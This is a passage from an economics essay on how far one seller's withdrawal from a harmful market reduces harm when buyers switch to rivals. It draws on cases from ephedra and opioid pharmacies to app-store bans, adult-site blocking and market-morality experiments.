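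Deaths didn't fall until after the ban. There were three in 2002, six in 2003 and seven in 2004, followed by one in 2005, none in 2006 and one in 2007. These numbers are too small to show that the companies' withdrawals had no effect, and some of the people who died in 2004 may have been using pills they had bought before the ban. The Associated Press found customers stocking up as soon as the FDA announced the ban; one spent $369 on ephedra tablets in a single visit.

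The early fall in poisonings is also hard to credit to the companies that left. Jerrold Leikin, one of the researchers who compiled the figures, thought it could have been a natural fluctuation. Publicity is another possible cause, particularly after the baseball player Steve Bechler died in February 2003 and an autopsy linked his death to ephedra. Illinois and New York banned sales that year. Checkout data in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sales of Products With Ephedra Slipping Amid Rising Concern* showed that sales of Metabolife's main ephedra pill had already dropped by 30 percent in a year before GNC or CVS stopped selling ephedra.

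The evidence that the ban worked is stronger, because poisonings almost disappeared after it and stayed rare, but the threat of lawsuits may have helped. A federal judge in Utah struck down the ban in April 2005, and an appeals court didn't restore it until August 2006, yet deaths remained at one a year or fewer. Some people read the Utah ruling as covering only low doses, which may have limited its effect. But large retailers had also found replacements by then, and selling ephedra would still have exposed them to lawsuits.

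### What buyers took instead

The decline in ephedra poisonings doesn't show how much safer people were, because many switched to other stimulants. When GNC announced in May 2003 that it would stop selling ephedra, its chief executive reported a strong rise in demand for substitutes, according to Pink Sheet. The chain could therefore keep some of the money its customers had been spending on ephedra.

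The FDA estimated that between two thirds and all of ephedra's users would switch to other supplements sold for the same purposes, but it had little evidence for this. One company had lost about a third of its sales after taking ephedra out of a product, while another sold more of the ephedra-free version than it had of the original. Many of the new products contained bitter orange, a source of the stimulant synephrine, which is chemically similar to ephedrine. Bill Gurley, a medical researcher who had studied supplements, told the Los Angeles Times that the makers were "just substituting a horse for a zebra". EAS launched a bitter orange product as it announced its withdrawal from ephedra, according to Natural Products Insider's *EAS, 7-Eleven Say No to Ephedra* (2003).

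If two thirds of users switched, the ban would break even if the substitutes were 1.5 times as harmful as ephedra. If all of them switched, equally dangerous substitutes would cancel the ban's benefits, a possibility the FDA acknowledged. Nobody had tested bitter orange well enough to know how dangerous it was. The companies' own withdrawals had another problem, because customers who didn't want a substitute could buy ephedra elsewhere.

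A later stimulant, DMAA, seems to have been marketed as another replacement. According to *Surveillance of the armed forces as a sentinel system*, the FDA had received more than 100 reports of illness among DMAA users, including six deaths, before it told manufacturers to stop selling the stimulant in 2013. Ephedra had drawn nearly 15,000 reports. The difference suggests DMAA did less harm in total, though it may only reflect fewer users or less publicity.

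### Testing supplements before they reach the shelf

When a company drops one ingredient, buyers still have to judge all the others. Independent testing could help. *Clinical Implications of Herbal Supplements in Conventional Medical Practice* names three organizations, ConsumerLab.com, NSF International and U.S. Pharmacopeia, that test supplements and let makers put a seal on products that pass. In Akerlof's terms, the seal lets a careful maker charge more for its products.

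But buyers have to look for the seal. *Dietary Supplements—For Whom?* cites surveys in which half of respondents thought supplements were monitored as closely as over-the-counter medicines. People who believe this have little reason to pay more for a tested product. A retailer can protect even customers who don't look for the seal by stocking only products that have passed testing. The makers it turns away can still sell through other shops or online.

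Some products on sale online would probably fail such tests. *Multi-Class Determination of 64 Illicit Compounds in Dietary Supplements* (2020) tested 200 supplements from ten websites and found illicit compounds in 27 of them, including 16 of the 94 weight-loss products. The most common compound was synephrine, which American makers had openly adopted to replace ephedra. A 2021 study by Lai and colleagues, reviewed in *Safety and effectiveness of diet and detox teas for weight loss* (2026), examined 105 online products advertised as containing ephedra or something like it, and some still listed the banned ingredient. Because Lai and colleagues looked specifically for products advertised this way, their results don't show how common such products are among supplements in general.

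Ordinary shops sell doubtful products too. *Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements* (2024) analyzed products from shops on or near American military bases. Half of the products listed yohimbe or yohimbine, stimulants that some countries have banned from supplements, and some labels were inaccurate. Studies like these examine products at a single time, so they can't show whether a supplement that one retailer rejects turns up at another. Researchers would have to follow rejected products and measure their total sales before and after the rejection.

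### When customers prefer a lax seller

A seal of quality doesn't help a garage that inspects vehicles strictly, because drivers who need their cars to pass, for example on exhaust emissions, would rather go to a garage that will pass them. Janssen and Zhang (2020), in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, cite research by Bennett and colleagues in New York and by Habte and colleagues in Sweden which found that more competition gives garages a stronger incentive to be lenient. That leniency mainly harms other people, who breathe the exhaust.

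American pharmacists face a similar pressure. The law requires them to refuse an opioid prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose, but they earn money by filling it. Janssen and Zhang (2023) used federal records of opioid shipments to pharmacies from 2006 to 2012 and found that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1 percent more opioids than chain pharmacies. For OxyContin, a brand especially popular with people who misused opioids, the difference was 60.5 percent.

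Independent pharmacies might simply have had more convenient locations or sicker customers. The 2020 version therefore examined 371 independent pharmacies that chains bought. Before the purchase, they dispensed about as much as other independents. Afterwards they dispensed less, by 31.7 percent for all opioids and 43 percent for OxyContin, measured against the average for all pharmacies. This is good evidence that ownership affected how much a pharmacy sold. It doesn't show what happened to total opioid use, since customers could have gone to another independent nearby.

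A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean greater care either, because strict pharmacies may turn away people in real pain. To separate medical from nonmedical demand, Janssen and Zhang used a change in August 2010, when OxyContin's manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was hard to crush. The new pills were less useful for getting high but just as effective against pain. OxyContin sales then fell sharply at independent pharmacies and only slightly at chains. In 2020, Janssen and Zhang attributed half of the original gap to nonmedical use, and in the published version they attributed at least a third. Some of the rest may have come from ordinary patients who preferred the independents' service.

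Independent pharmacies may have been laxer partly because they had less to lose if they were caught. Small chains behaved more like independents than like large chains, which supports this explanation. Independents also knew less about what their customers had bought elsewhere. When four states required pharmacists to check a shared database of prescriptions, the OxyContin gap between independents and chains narrowed by about 15 percent.

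Competition seems to have made the problem worse. Before the pills changed, each new competitor within a mile reduced a chain pharmacy's monthly OxyContin sales by the equivalent of 1.3 grams of morphine, but an independent's by only about 0.2 grams. After the change, chains lost about 0.2 grams and independents 0.7. Janssen and Zhang infer that independents had been making up for lost patients by selling to nonmedical users, and could no longer do so. These amounts are small compared with the roughly 27 grams of OxyContin, on the same measure, that the average pharmacy dispensed each month.

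### Where a pharmacy's customers go

Pharmacy closures offer a way to estimate D. In *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025) identified about 800 pharmacies that disappeared from the shipment records between 2006 and 2010 after their opioid sales had risen by at least half in a year. They took these to be shutdowns by the authorities, because a pharmacy with fast-growing sales was unlikely to close for lack of business. After a closure, total opioid shipments within five miles fell by about 5 percent, while shipments to the remaining pharmacies rose by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

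Those figures imply that the closed pharmacy had supplied about 6 percent of the area's opioids and that its rivals picked up about a sixth of its sales (a D of about 0.16). That is surprisingly low for a place with many other pharmacies. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the kind of customers these pharmacies had. Patients with a genuine prescription can fill it almost anywhere, but nonmedical users need a pharmacy willing to serve them.

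Some of these users may have traveled further. Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern within ten miles, but they cite a study by Soliman that used a radius of 100 miles. After a crackdown on a pharmacy, that study found little change in total opioid sales, while the share of pharmacies with suspicious sales rose by 8 percent. Other lax pharmacies may have taken over the business, though the loss of a single pharmacy would be hard to detect in such a large area.

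As with Badger Guns & Ammo, these closures removed some of the laxest sellers. A careful pharmacy that starts refusing suspicious prescriptions leaves the lax ones open, so D for its refusals is probably much higher than 0.16. Gui and colleagues estimate from a model that about 8 percent of pharmacies in the ten states they studied were very likely to be selling for nonmedical use. A determined buyer refused at one pharmacy may therefore have to try several others, but will probably find one that will sell eventually.

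State laws can move sales in the same way. Several states passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that regularly prescribe painkillers without medical need. *Supply-Side Opioid Restrictions and the Retail Pharmacy Market* (Burton and Churchill, 2025) found that these laws reduced pharmacies' sales and employment, especially at standalone pharmacies and in highly competitive areas. Pharmacies just across the border, in states without such laws, sold more and hired more people. These figures cover everything the pharmacies sold, not only opioids, so they show that some business moved but not what share of opioid sales did.

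People who can't find a willing pharmacy may turn to the black market, where drugs can be more dangerous. Gui and colleagues simulated closing the ten most suspicious pharmacies in every county. Pharmacies' supply of opioids for nonmedical use fell by more than a quarter. But increased black-market use offset over a third of the fall in people's likelihood of getting opioids from pharmacies for nonmedical use. If a third of the lost doses moved to the black market, total harm would rise once a black-market dose was more than three times as harmful as a pharmacy dose. That is quite possible when the replacement is heroin or fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid.

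Purdue's new pills may have had a similar effect even though the pharmacies stayed open. Janssen and Zhang saw no sudden change in sales of other prescription opioids when the old pills disappeared, which suggests that few OxyContin users switched to other pills from pharmacies. This evidence is weak because OxyContin made up only about 8 percent of the opioids pharmacies dispensed, so even a large shift among its users could have been hard to see in the total. Gui and colleagues report that research by Alpert, Powell and Pacula, and by Evans, Lieber and Power, links the timing of the change to a move toward heroin and later fentanyl. The harm from switching to heroin could appear almost immediately, but any benefit from fewer people becoming addicted to OxyContin would take years to build up. A study that followed users for only a year or two could make the safer pill look worse than it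 was.

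## App stores and other gatekeepers: when one firm controls access to many sellers

An app store can turn away sellers, while a careful pharmacy can turn away only its own customers. Most iPhone users get their apps from Apple's App Store, and most Android users get theirs from Google Play. This makes Apple and Google gatekeepers, firms whose rules determine which other sellers can reach buyers.

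Suppose 50 lenders offer payday loans through apps in one store. If one lender withdraws, its customers can find the other 49 with the same search, so the diversion ratio, D, will be close to 1. If the store bans all 50, none can pick up another's customers there. Borrowers may still reach a lender through its website or an app from outside the store. They could also use a rival company's store, though few will buy a second phone to do so.

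A banned seller can also return to the same store under a new name, or with a description that hides what its app does. The store then gives up fewer sales than it announced. If it bans apps that total 1,000 downloads a month, but 400 of those downloads continue through disguised apps, q is only 600. If 300 of those 600 move to websites, D is 0.5 and total downloads fall by 300, less than a third of the original 1,000.

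### High-cost loans in the United States

Google first restricted high-cost loans in its advertising business. In *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products*, Graff (2016), a Google policy director, announced that from July 13, 2016 the company would refuse ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with a yearly rate of 36 percent or more. Graff wrote that such loans could lead to unaffordable payments and high default rates. The ban started a little late, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Finally Drops Payday Loan & High Interest Loan Ads* (2016) found that searches still brought up payday ads on August 2 but not the next morning.

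According to deBanked's *Google Bans Loan Apps From App Store*, the ban affected LendUp, a lender in which Google's venture-capital arm had just invested and whose loans could cost more than 400 percent a year. LendUp's chief executive supported the ban, arguing that lenders would have to compete in the unpaid search results, where safer lenders could do well. But payday lenders could also use those results to get around the ban, because anyone who searched for a loan could still click through to a lender's website. The ban probably had the most effect on people who would have borrowed only because they saw an ad.

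In August 2019 Google applied the 36 percent limit to American loan apps in its store, according to Android Authority (2020). Google also refused apps for loans that borrowers had to repay in full within 60 days. Under the 36 percent limit alone, a lender could charge only about $5 on a two-week loan of $375, compared with the usual $56. Yet deBanked found hundreds of payday loan apps still available that October.

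Apple had no similar ban at the time, PYMNTS reported, so for about a year a lender that lost its Android app could still offer one for iPhones. Apple then added a rate limit in an update to its store guidelines, according to 9to5Mac. PYMNTS's *Apple Revamps App Store Guidelines For Games, Classes* dates the update to September 11, 2020. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* caps the yearly rate at 36 percent, including fees, and forbids lenders from requiring full repayment within 60 days.

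With both stores closed to payday loans, lenders could still use their websites or offer a product that the rules define differently. Google's *Financial Services* policy doesn't count revolving credit lines as personal loans, and it puts earned-wage services in a separate category. Google suggests that 1 to 5 percent of the advance is a reasonable fee for these services. A worker who pays $5 to get $100 a week early pays a yearly rate of about 260 percent. The service may still do less harm than a payday loan, because Google's definition rules out interest and late penalties and limits the advance to wages already earned.

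No study appears to have measured whether Americans borrowed less because of either company's rules. When the authorities closed some online lenders in 2013, many borrowers borrowed less instead of switching, but those lenders lost their websites as well.

### Loan apps in India and Kenya

In India, Google has struggled to keep banned lenders out of its store. Reuters' *Some lending apps thrive on India's Google Play despite policy violations* (2021) identified at least ten apps that broke the 60-day rule and had millions of downloads between them. Google took down four after Reuters pointed them out. Early that year, a working group at India's central bank found more than 1,100 loan apps across 81 app stores and judged over 600 of them illegal, according to The Hindu.

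Google then removed more than 2,000 apps between January and August 2022, according to Business Standard, and over 2,200 in the following twelve months, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Mulls To Set Up Digital India Trust Agency*. That total is almost four times the number of apps the working group had found in all 81 stores. The working group may have missed some, but the difference suggests that new apps kept replacing the ones Google removed. The number of removals is therefore weak evidence of whether people borrowed less.

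Google later accepted loan apps only from lenders that the central bank regulates and from those lenders' partners. This hasn't kept out every abusive lender. On July 21, 2026, India's cybercrime agency gave Google three hours to remove five loan apps whose operators had allegedly harassed borrowers and demanded exorbitant interest, according to The Week (2026). In August the agency ordered Google to remove six more, then another three. The operators of the six had reportedly advertised them in Google's own store (Outlook Business).

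The 81 stores gave banned lenders many alternatives, but Reuters noted that the vast majority of Indians get their apps from Google Play. A lender probably gained more by returning there under a new name than by moving to a store that few people use.

A Google representative told Business Standard that the company scans each app but that the crimes happen outside the apps. A scan can't detect a debt collector's threats, but it can show whether a loan app asks for access to private data. Google bars loan apps from reading a borrower's contacts, photos or precise location. *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) examined approved loan apps in several countries and found that 41 percent of those in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines broke Google's rules (69 of 191, 9 of 11 and 28 of 56, respectively). Asking for access doesn't prove that a lender misused the data, but Google could have caught these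 violations before listing the apps.

When Google removed loan apps in Kenya, it was carrying out a law, so the removals were not restraint in the strict sense. The central bank had begun to license digital lenders, and Google required each lender to show a license or proof that it had applied for one. Proof of an application kept an app in the store for only 45 more days, while the central bank took two or three months to license about 11 companies, according to TechCabal (2023). Google removed hundreds of Kenyan loan apps when their time ran out. The head of a Kenyan financial marketplace expected lenders that had applied to stay in the store. TechCabal reported that the market was splitting into a licensed tier and an unlicensed one. This suggests that some lenders kept operating without a license, but it doesn't show how many customers they kept.

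### Vaping apps

Apple stopped accepting new vaping apps in June 2019. On November 15 it removed the 181 already in its store (Lieberman, 2019, *Apple Dumps Vaping-Related Apps Amid Public Health Crisis*). Apple cited deaths and lung injuries that health experts had linked to vaping. According to Tobacco Asia, anyone who already had one of the apps could keep it and move it to a new phone, so the removal blocked only new downloads.

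The apps included news, games, and controls for the temperature and lighting of vaping devices. Shops still sold the devices, so removing the apps could reduce vaping only indirectly, mainly by reducing its promotion. Meacham, Vogel and Thrul (2020), in *Vaping-Related Mobile Apps Available in the Google Play Store*, point out that Apple might have shielded young people from content that glamorized vaping but also denied adults information and controls they used to vape more safely.

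Google didn't immediately follow Apple. Meacham and colleagues searched Google's store a month later and easily found 100 apps to review. We can learn little about D from this, because iPhone owners couldn't install those apps. No study appears to have measured whether anyone vaped less after Apple's decision.

### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. The app causes the harm directly, so removing it could help more than removing a vaping game. Google explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people, while Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

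Both stores nevertheless carried many such apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026) says people had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and that the apps had earned over $117 million, with the stores taking a share. The number of downloads overstates how often people made fake nudes, since some of these apps were general photo-editing or face-swapping tools.

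Both companies removed apps after hearing from the group and from the broadcaster CNBC. The group then tested how easily someone could find a replacement. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, Tech Transparency Project researchers searched each store for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap". They tried the first ten results for each term on AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

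| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps found in January 2026 | 47 | 55 |
| Apps removed after the January findings | 28 | More than 24 |
| Different apps in the April search results | 46 | 49 |
| Of those, apps that could undress a woman | 18 | 20 |
| Apps removed after the April findings | 15 | 7 |

The January and April counts came from different methods, so they don't show whether the total number of nudify apps fell, but they do show that a user who lost one app could quickly find another. Both stores made this easier by selling ads for nudify apps and suggesting search terms that led to more of them. When a store enforces a ban this loosely, the apps it misses can pick up the customers of those it removes, much as they would if a single seller had left the market.

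Some apps became more restrictive instead of being removed. In January, DreamFace and RemakeFace could show a woman nude, but by April they would only show her in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project argues that this still broke Google's rules, but it probably did less harm. Google said in April that it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that both stores still offered such apps that month.

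### Whether large partners get easier treatment

At the time of the January findings, Apple and Google were already under pressure to remove Grok, a much better-known AI app from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had used it to make sexual images of real people on the social network X. Apple threatened to remove Grok but didn't, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026). In the same month, Apple removed 28 lesser-known apps within about a week of hearing about them.

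This may have been favoritism, but some small developers also kept their apps in the stores after making changes. Another app, Reface, stayed on Google Play after Google investigated it and, according to the developer's lawyer, found no violation.

Apple's threat to remove the app may also have reduced harm more than removal would have. If Apple had removed it, people could still have used Grok through a web browser, where Apple's rules don't apply. The threat gave xAI a reason to change how Grok behaved. By April, Grok's own apps refused to undress the women in the Tech Transparency Project's test photos. xAI was also facing investigations and lawsuits, so Apple can't take all the credit.

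The refusals didn't extend to every app built on Grok. Uncensored AI, an app in Apple's store, sent users' photos to xAI and returned a topless image during the group's tests. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and tightened the settings. A store that checks only the best-known app can therefore miss smaller apps that use the same AI model. xAI was also a gatekeeper, since it could have blocked such images for every developer using its model.

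### When Pornhub left American states

Better evidence exists on how users respond when a website restricts access. In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to verify that visitors were adults, and 24 other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked everyone in most of those states. The laws prompted this but required only age checks, so Pornhub gave up more than it had to. Its closest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, stayed open without checking ages.

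*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that had passed age verification laws with a weighted combination of states that had not. After three months, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen 51 percent, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen 48.1 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a device appear to be in another state, had risen 23.6 percent.

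The first two percentages have different starting points, so they don't show that nearly all the lost visits moved to the other site. If people had been searching for the first site 100 times and the second 50 times, the first would have lost 51 searches and the second gained 24. The data also can't identify the real state of people who search through a VPN, so they may overstate the first site's losses.

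Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. The records included the time people spent on each site and their home location, even when they used a VPN. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Roughly 30 more continued on the restricted sites through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without restrictions, and 10 stopped.

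The restricted sites therefore lost about 20 hours and their rivals gained 10, so D was about 0.5, which is surprisingly low for a product with free, easy-to-reach substitutes. Total viewing fell by only a tenth because half the market didn't take part and most visitors to the restricted sites bypassed the block. If an hour on the unrestricted sites were more than twice as harmful as an hour on the restricted ones, total harm would have risen despite the drop in viewing. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25, which some people might have expected to be the worst.

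If Pornhub had been the only site to leave, D would probably have been higher, because the other sites that complied would have remained fully open. The laws were meant to protect children, but the study covers only adults and followed them for only about two months after each block. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, so the effect on minors remains unclear.

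Pornhub had earlier acted more like an app store. After a *New York Times* article about child pornography on the site, it removed every video from unverified users. Brown and colleagues cite research by Madio and others that found the removal sent some of Pornhub's traffic to competing sites. But traffic is a poor measure of the harm here, because what matters to someone whose abuse appears in a video is whether that video turns up on another site.

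### Craigslist and Backpage

Craigslist, the classified-ads site, closed its adult services section on September 3, 2010, under pressure from state attorneys general and campaign groups. A company representative told Congress that the advertisers would move to "countless other venues", according to eWeek. The section had been growing, and ClickZ's *Craigslist Could Lose $15 Million After Removing Sex Ads* reports a consultancy's projection that it would have earned $44.6 million that year.

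At first, rivals replaced little of that revenue. ClickZ's *Study*, citing the same consultancy, reports that Craigslist earned about $3.7 million a month from these ads before the closure. In September its main rival, Backpage, earned $221,000 more from adult ads than in August, and four smaller sites together gained another $199,000. These gains equaled about 11 percent of Craigslist's lost revenue, giving a D of 0.11 measured in revenue.

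The share of ads that moved may have been much larger, because prices varied widely. Backpage earned about $16 per listing in September, while MyRedBook, one of the smaller sites, earned about 44 cents. Thousands of ads could have moved to cheap or free sites with hardly any effect on the revenue figures. One month was also too short for many advertisers to settle on a new site.

Over the next few years Backpage became far larger than Craigslist's adult section had ever been. Its revenue rose from $5.3 million in 2008 to $135 million in 2014, according to a Senate investigation described in the Los Angeles Times' *Backpage shuts down adult section, citing government pressure and unlawful censorship campaign* (2017). An analysis cited in the Washington Times (2017) put Backpage's share of online sex advertising in 2013 at more than 80 percent. But the site was already growing quickly before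 Craigslist closed its section. In August 2010 its adult ads were bringing in $17.4 million a year, more than three times its total revenue in 2008, so some of its later growth would probably have happened anyway. Even so, D was almost certainly well above 0.11 in the long run.

Backpage may also have been the more harmful site. Senate investigators concluded that it had knowingly facilitated prostitution and child sex trafficking, and found that its staff edited suspicious ads to keep them online. If Craigslist had screened its ads more honestly, each ad that moved to Backpage would have done more harm there than on Craigslist.

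Some researchers think closing the section was harmful for another reason. Techdirt's *New Study Says The Removal Of Craigslist Erotic Services Pages* describes a study that estimated Craigslist's erotic section had reduced killings of women by as much as 10 to 17 percent, possibly because sex workers could screen clients online. An effect that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that where the section didn't exist, it could have saved at least a tenth of all murdered women. If the screening did help, sex workers who moved to Backpage could have kept some of the benefit.

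### Whose interests the rules serve

Gatekeepers write rules to protect their business as well as their users. Apple's guidelines, which limit loan rates and ban vaping apps, also forbid any app that works like a rival App Store. Its reviewers enforce all of these rules, and developers have to trust Apple to keep its commercial interests separate from its concern for users.

Both companies had a reason to be lax about nudify apps because they took a share of the revenue, but it wasn't a strong reason. In April the Tech Transparency Project estimated the lifetime revenue of the apps it had found at $122 million. Even if the stores kept 30 percent, two of the world's richest companies would have divided about $37 million. They may have found it cheaper to wait for complaints than to test every app properly.

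Sellers complain that gatekeepers have too much power over legal businesses. An American lenders' group told the Wall Street Journal that Google's limit hurt "legitimate operators" and customers looking for legal loans. Julie Hill, a finance scholar quoted in Bank Innovation, accepted that businesses should generally choose their partners but worried about cases where "it's the platform that makes the market". Inc42's *India's Digital Lenders Take On Google Play Store Over Loan App Crackdown* reports that Indian lenders accused Google of acting as a "super regulator" and leaving up Chinese apps that broke the same rules.

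These complaints come from companies that lost business, but the problem they describe is real. If a shop wrongly refuses a harmless product, the maker can sell it through another shop. But a lender that Google wrongly removes in India loses access to most of its market, and its customers may end up with a worse lender. A gatekeeper's control keeps D low when its decisions are right, but also makes its mistakes harder to get around.

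### If the stores have to compete

Laws that open phones to other app stores reduce a gatekeeper's control over which apps reach users, and may make its restraint less effective. Developers in the European Union can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces or their own websites, and those in Japan can use other marketplaces. Apple still reviews these apps, but under fewer rules, which don't include its bans on pornography and vaping apps or its limits on loans. An app that Apple rejects from the App Store on those grounds can still reach iPhones if another marketplace accepts it.

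The App Association (2022), a trade group, warned that American bills to open the app stores could prevent the stores from removing medical apps that give inaccurate information. Opening a store need not have this effect, because Apple's rule on such apps still applies under the European and Japanese systems. Lawmakers can decide which safety rules every marketplace must keep.

How much other app stores weaken a gatekeeper's restraint also depends on whether people use them. India had at least 81 app stores, but most people stayed with Google Play, which also carried many of the abusive lenders' apps. More competition would do little to weaken a rule that the main store already enforces badly. It could do more to weaken Apple's ban on pornography, though that ban covers only apps. Apple reminds developers in its guidelines that "for everything else there is always the open Internet", and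 every iPhone comes with a browser.

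## Whether rivals copy a firm that holds back

A gatekeeper can make dozens of sellers hold back at once, but most firms control only their own sales. They usually can't reduce harm by much unless their rivals copy them. This copying is one of the indirect effects counted in S.

### When copying pays

Suppose ten equal firms share 1,000 sales a year of a harmful product, and buyers who lose one seller always go to another. Each firm sells 100. If one stops, the other nine sell about 111 each. If five stop, the other five sell 200 each, and if nine stop, the last sells all 1,000. Each firm that holds back therefore makes it more profitable for the rest to carry on. A high diversion ratio, D, cancels the direct benefit of restraint and also gives rivals more reason not to copy it.

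Customers, staff, insurers and investors can push rivals to copy a firm that holds back. While all ten firms in a market sell a risky product, an insurer may treat the risk as normal for the trade. Once five have stopped, it can more easily charge the others extra or refuse to cover them. Job applicants and business customers also have a larger number of careful firms to choose from. Each firm that stops selling the product therefore makes it harder for the rest to continue.

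Some rewards for holding back shrink as more firms do it, though. CVS wanted hospitals and doctors as partners. If it appealed to them partly because it was the only large chain that didn't sell cigarettes, a second chain would have gained less if it had stopped selling them too.

### Ten firms waiting for one another

A simple model shows how much can depend on a single firm. Each of ten firms has a threshold, which is the number of other firms that must hold back before it does too. A firm with a threshold of 0 holds back even if no other firm has, and a firm with a threshold of 9 waits for all the others.

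| Thresholds of the ten firms | Firms that end up holding back |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, **7**, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |

In the first row, the first firm's restraint is enough for the second to join, those two are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have joined. In the second row, the second firm waits for two others instead of one, so nobody follows the first. It looks as if its rivals don't care, although they are almost the same firms as before. In the third row, the same small change comes further along, and restraint spreads to six firms and stops.

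The firms in the second row could still all hold back if they made their promises together. Suppose every firm signs an agreement to hold back if enough of the others do. If all ten sign, each firm has nine others holding back with it, which meets even the highest threshold. So the number of firms that hold back can be ten rather than one if they can make binding conditional commitments instead of waiting to see what the others do.

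### Experiments on markets and morals

Researchers can test whether people's choices depend on what others do. In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers kept alive the ones that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

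Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) argued that their results pointed the opposite way. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) criticized the comparison because people who decided alone had chosen once, while those in the market had bargained ten times. Bartling and colleagues repeated the comparison in Zurich, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. When everyone chose once, 41 percent of those deciding alone and 42 percent of those bargaining would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Over ten rounds, the figures were 69 and 75 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

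The ten-round figures count anyone who accepted so little even once. When each person is counted by their median price instead, the share is about 57 percent with or without a market. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from giving people ten chances to lapse. A firm that has to decide every year whether to keep holding back also gets repeated chances to lapse.

### Testing "someone else will"

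Neither experiment tested the replacement argument, because either bargainer could save the mouse or the donation by refusing. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman designed a market in which refusing a trade might not save a donation. Five buyers and five sellers could make up to 15 trades, and each trade canceled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades were lucrative, but in the last three the buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share.

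In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so a seller who refused lowered the maximum number of trades from 15 to 12. In another, anyone could make all 15, so the others could replace every trade that someone refused. If everyone else trades as much as they can, D is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Participants made 78 percent of the possible trades in the first version and 99 percent in the second. In the second, 83 percent tried to trade even with only 20 cents to share. When the same people decided alone, only 9 percent were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents each.

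When Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who all valued the donation about equally, the groups still made nearly every trade, so a few unscrupulous traders did not produce the 99 percent by themselves.

Participants' expectations about others affected whether they tried to trade. Before one of the late trades, some participants learned that most people in an earlier session had tried to make it, and others learned that nobody in a different session had. The first group expected about seven of the other nine people to be active, and the second expected fewer than four. Among those due to make the first offer, 70 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second tried to trade. This is some of the best evidence that restraint can spread, because the researchers changed only what people believed about others. The effect weakened in later trades, probably because participants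 could see how their own market was behaving.

In the markets with several trades per person, trading also led participants to underestimate how much their peers cared about the donation. Firms could make the same mistake if they judge their rivals' attitudes by their sales. Each might then wait for its rivals to hold back, not realizing that they would be willing to join it.

### Whether a social norm helps

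A clear norm might stop people from using the excuse that someone else would take a deal they turned down. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the deal. They report that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect. The 2017 working version was more definite, reporting that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but tended to use it when there was no norm.

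The vaccine experiment suggests the opposite. Of 1,022 participants, 841 thought it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of donating €1.50, and people disapproved of trading about equally in every version of the market. Most participants still ignored this norm once others could replace them.

*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway on more familiar decisions. In the study, 2,414 Germans chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences, either a payment to them or a donation to a climate charity. In preliminary results, people chose the flight and the more polluting shirt more often after reading that someone else might buy them otherwise. They also expected more of the other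 participants to choose selfishly, so the excuse may weaken the social norm against such choices. A firm probably can't rely on public disapproval alone to hold its rivals back when each of them can see that refusing would achieve little.

### Letting people make conditional promises

*Social Norms and Market Behavior* (Riehm, Fugger and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing the threshold model. Its 2,576 participants came from the general German population, and most were buyers or sellers in online markets of about 600 people. Each trade canceled an €18 donation for vaccines. In the ordinary market, 39 percent chose to take part. When people could promise to stay out if a certain share of the others did too, 25 percent took part. Letting observers pay to fine traders reduced participation less, to 33 percent.

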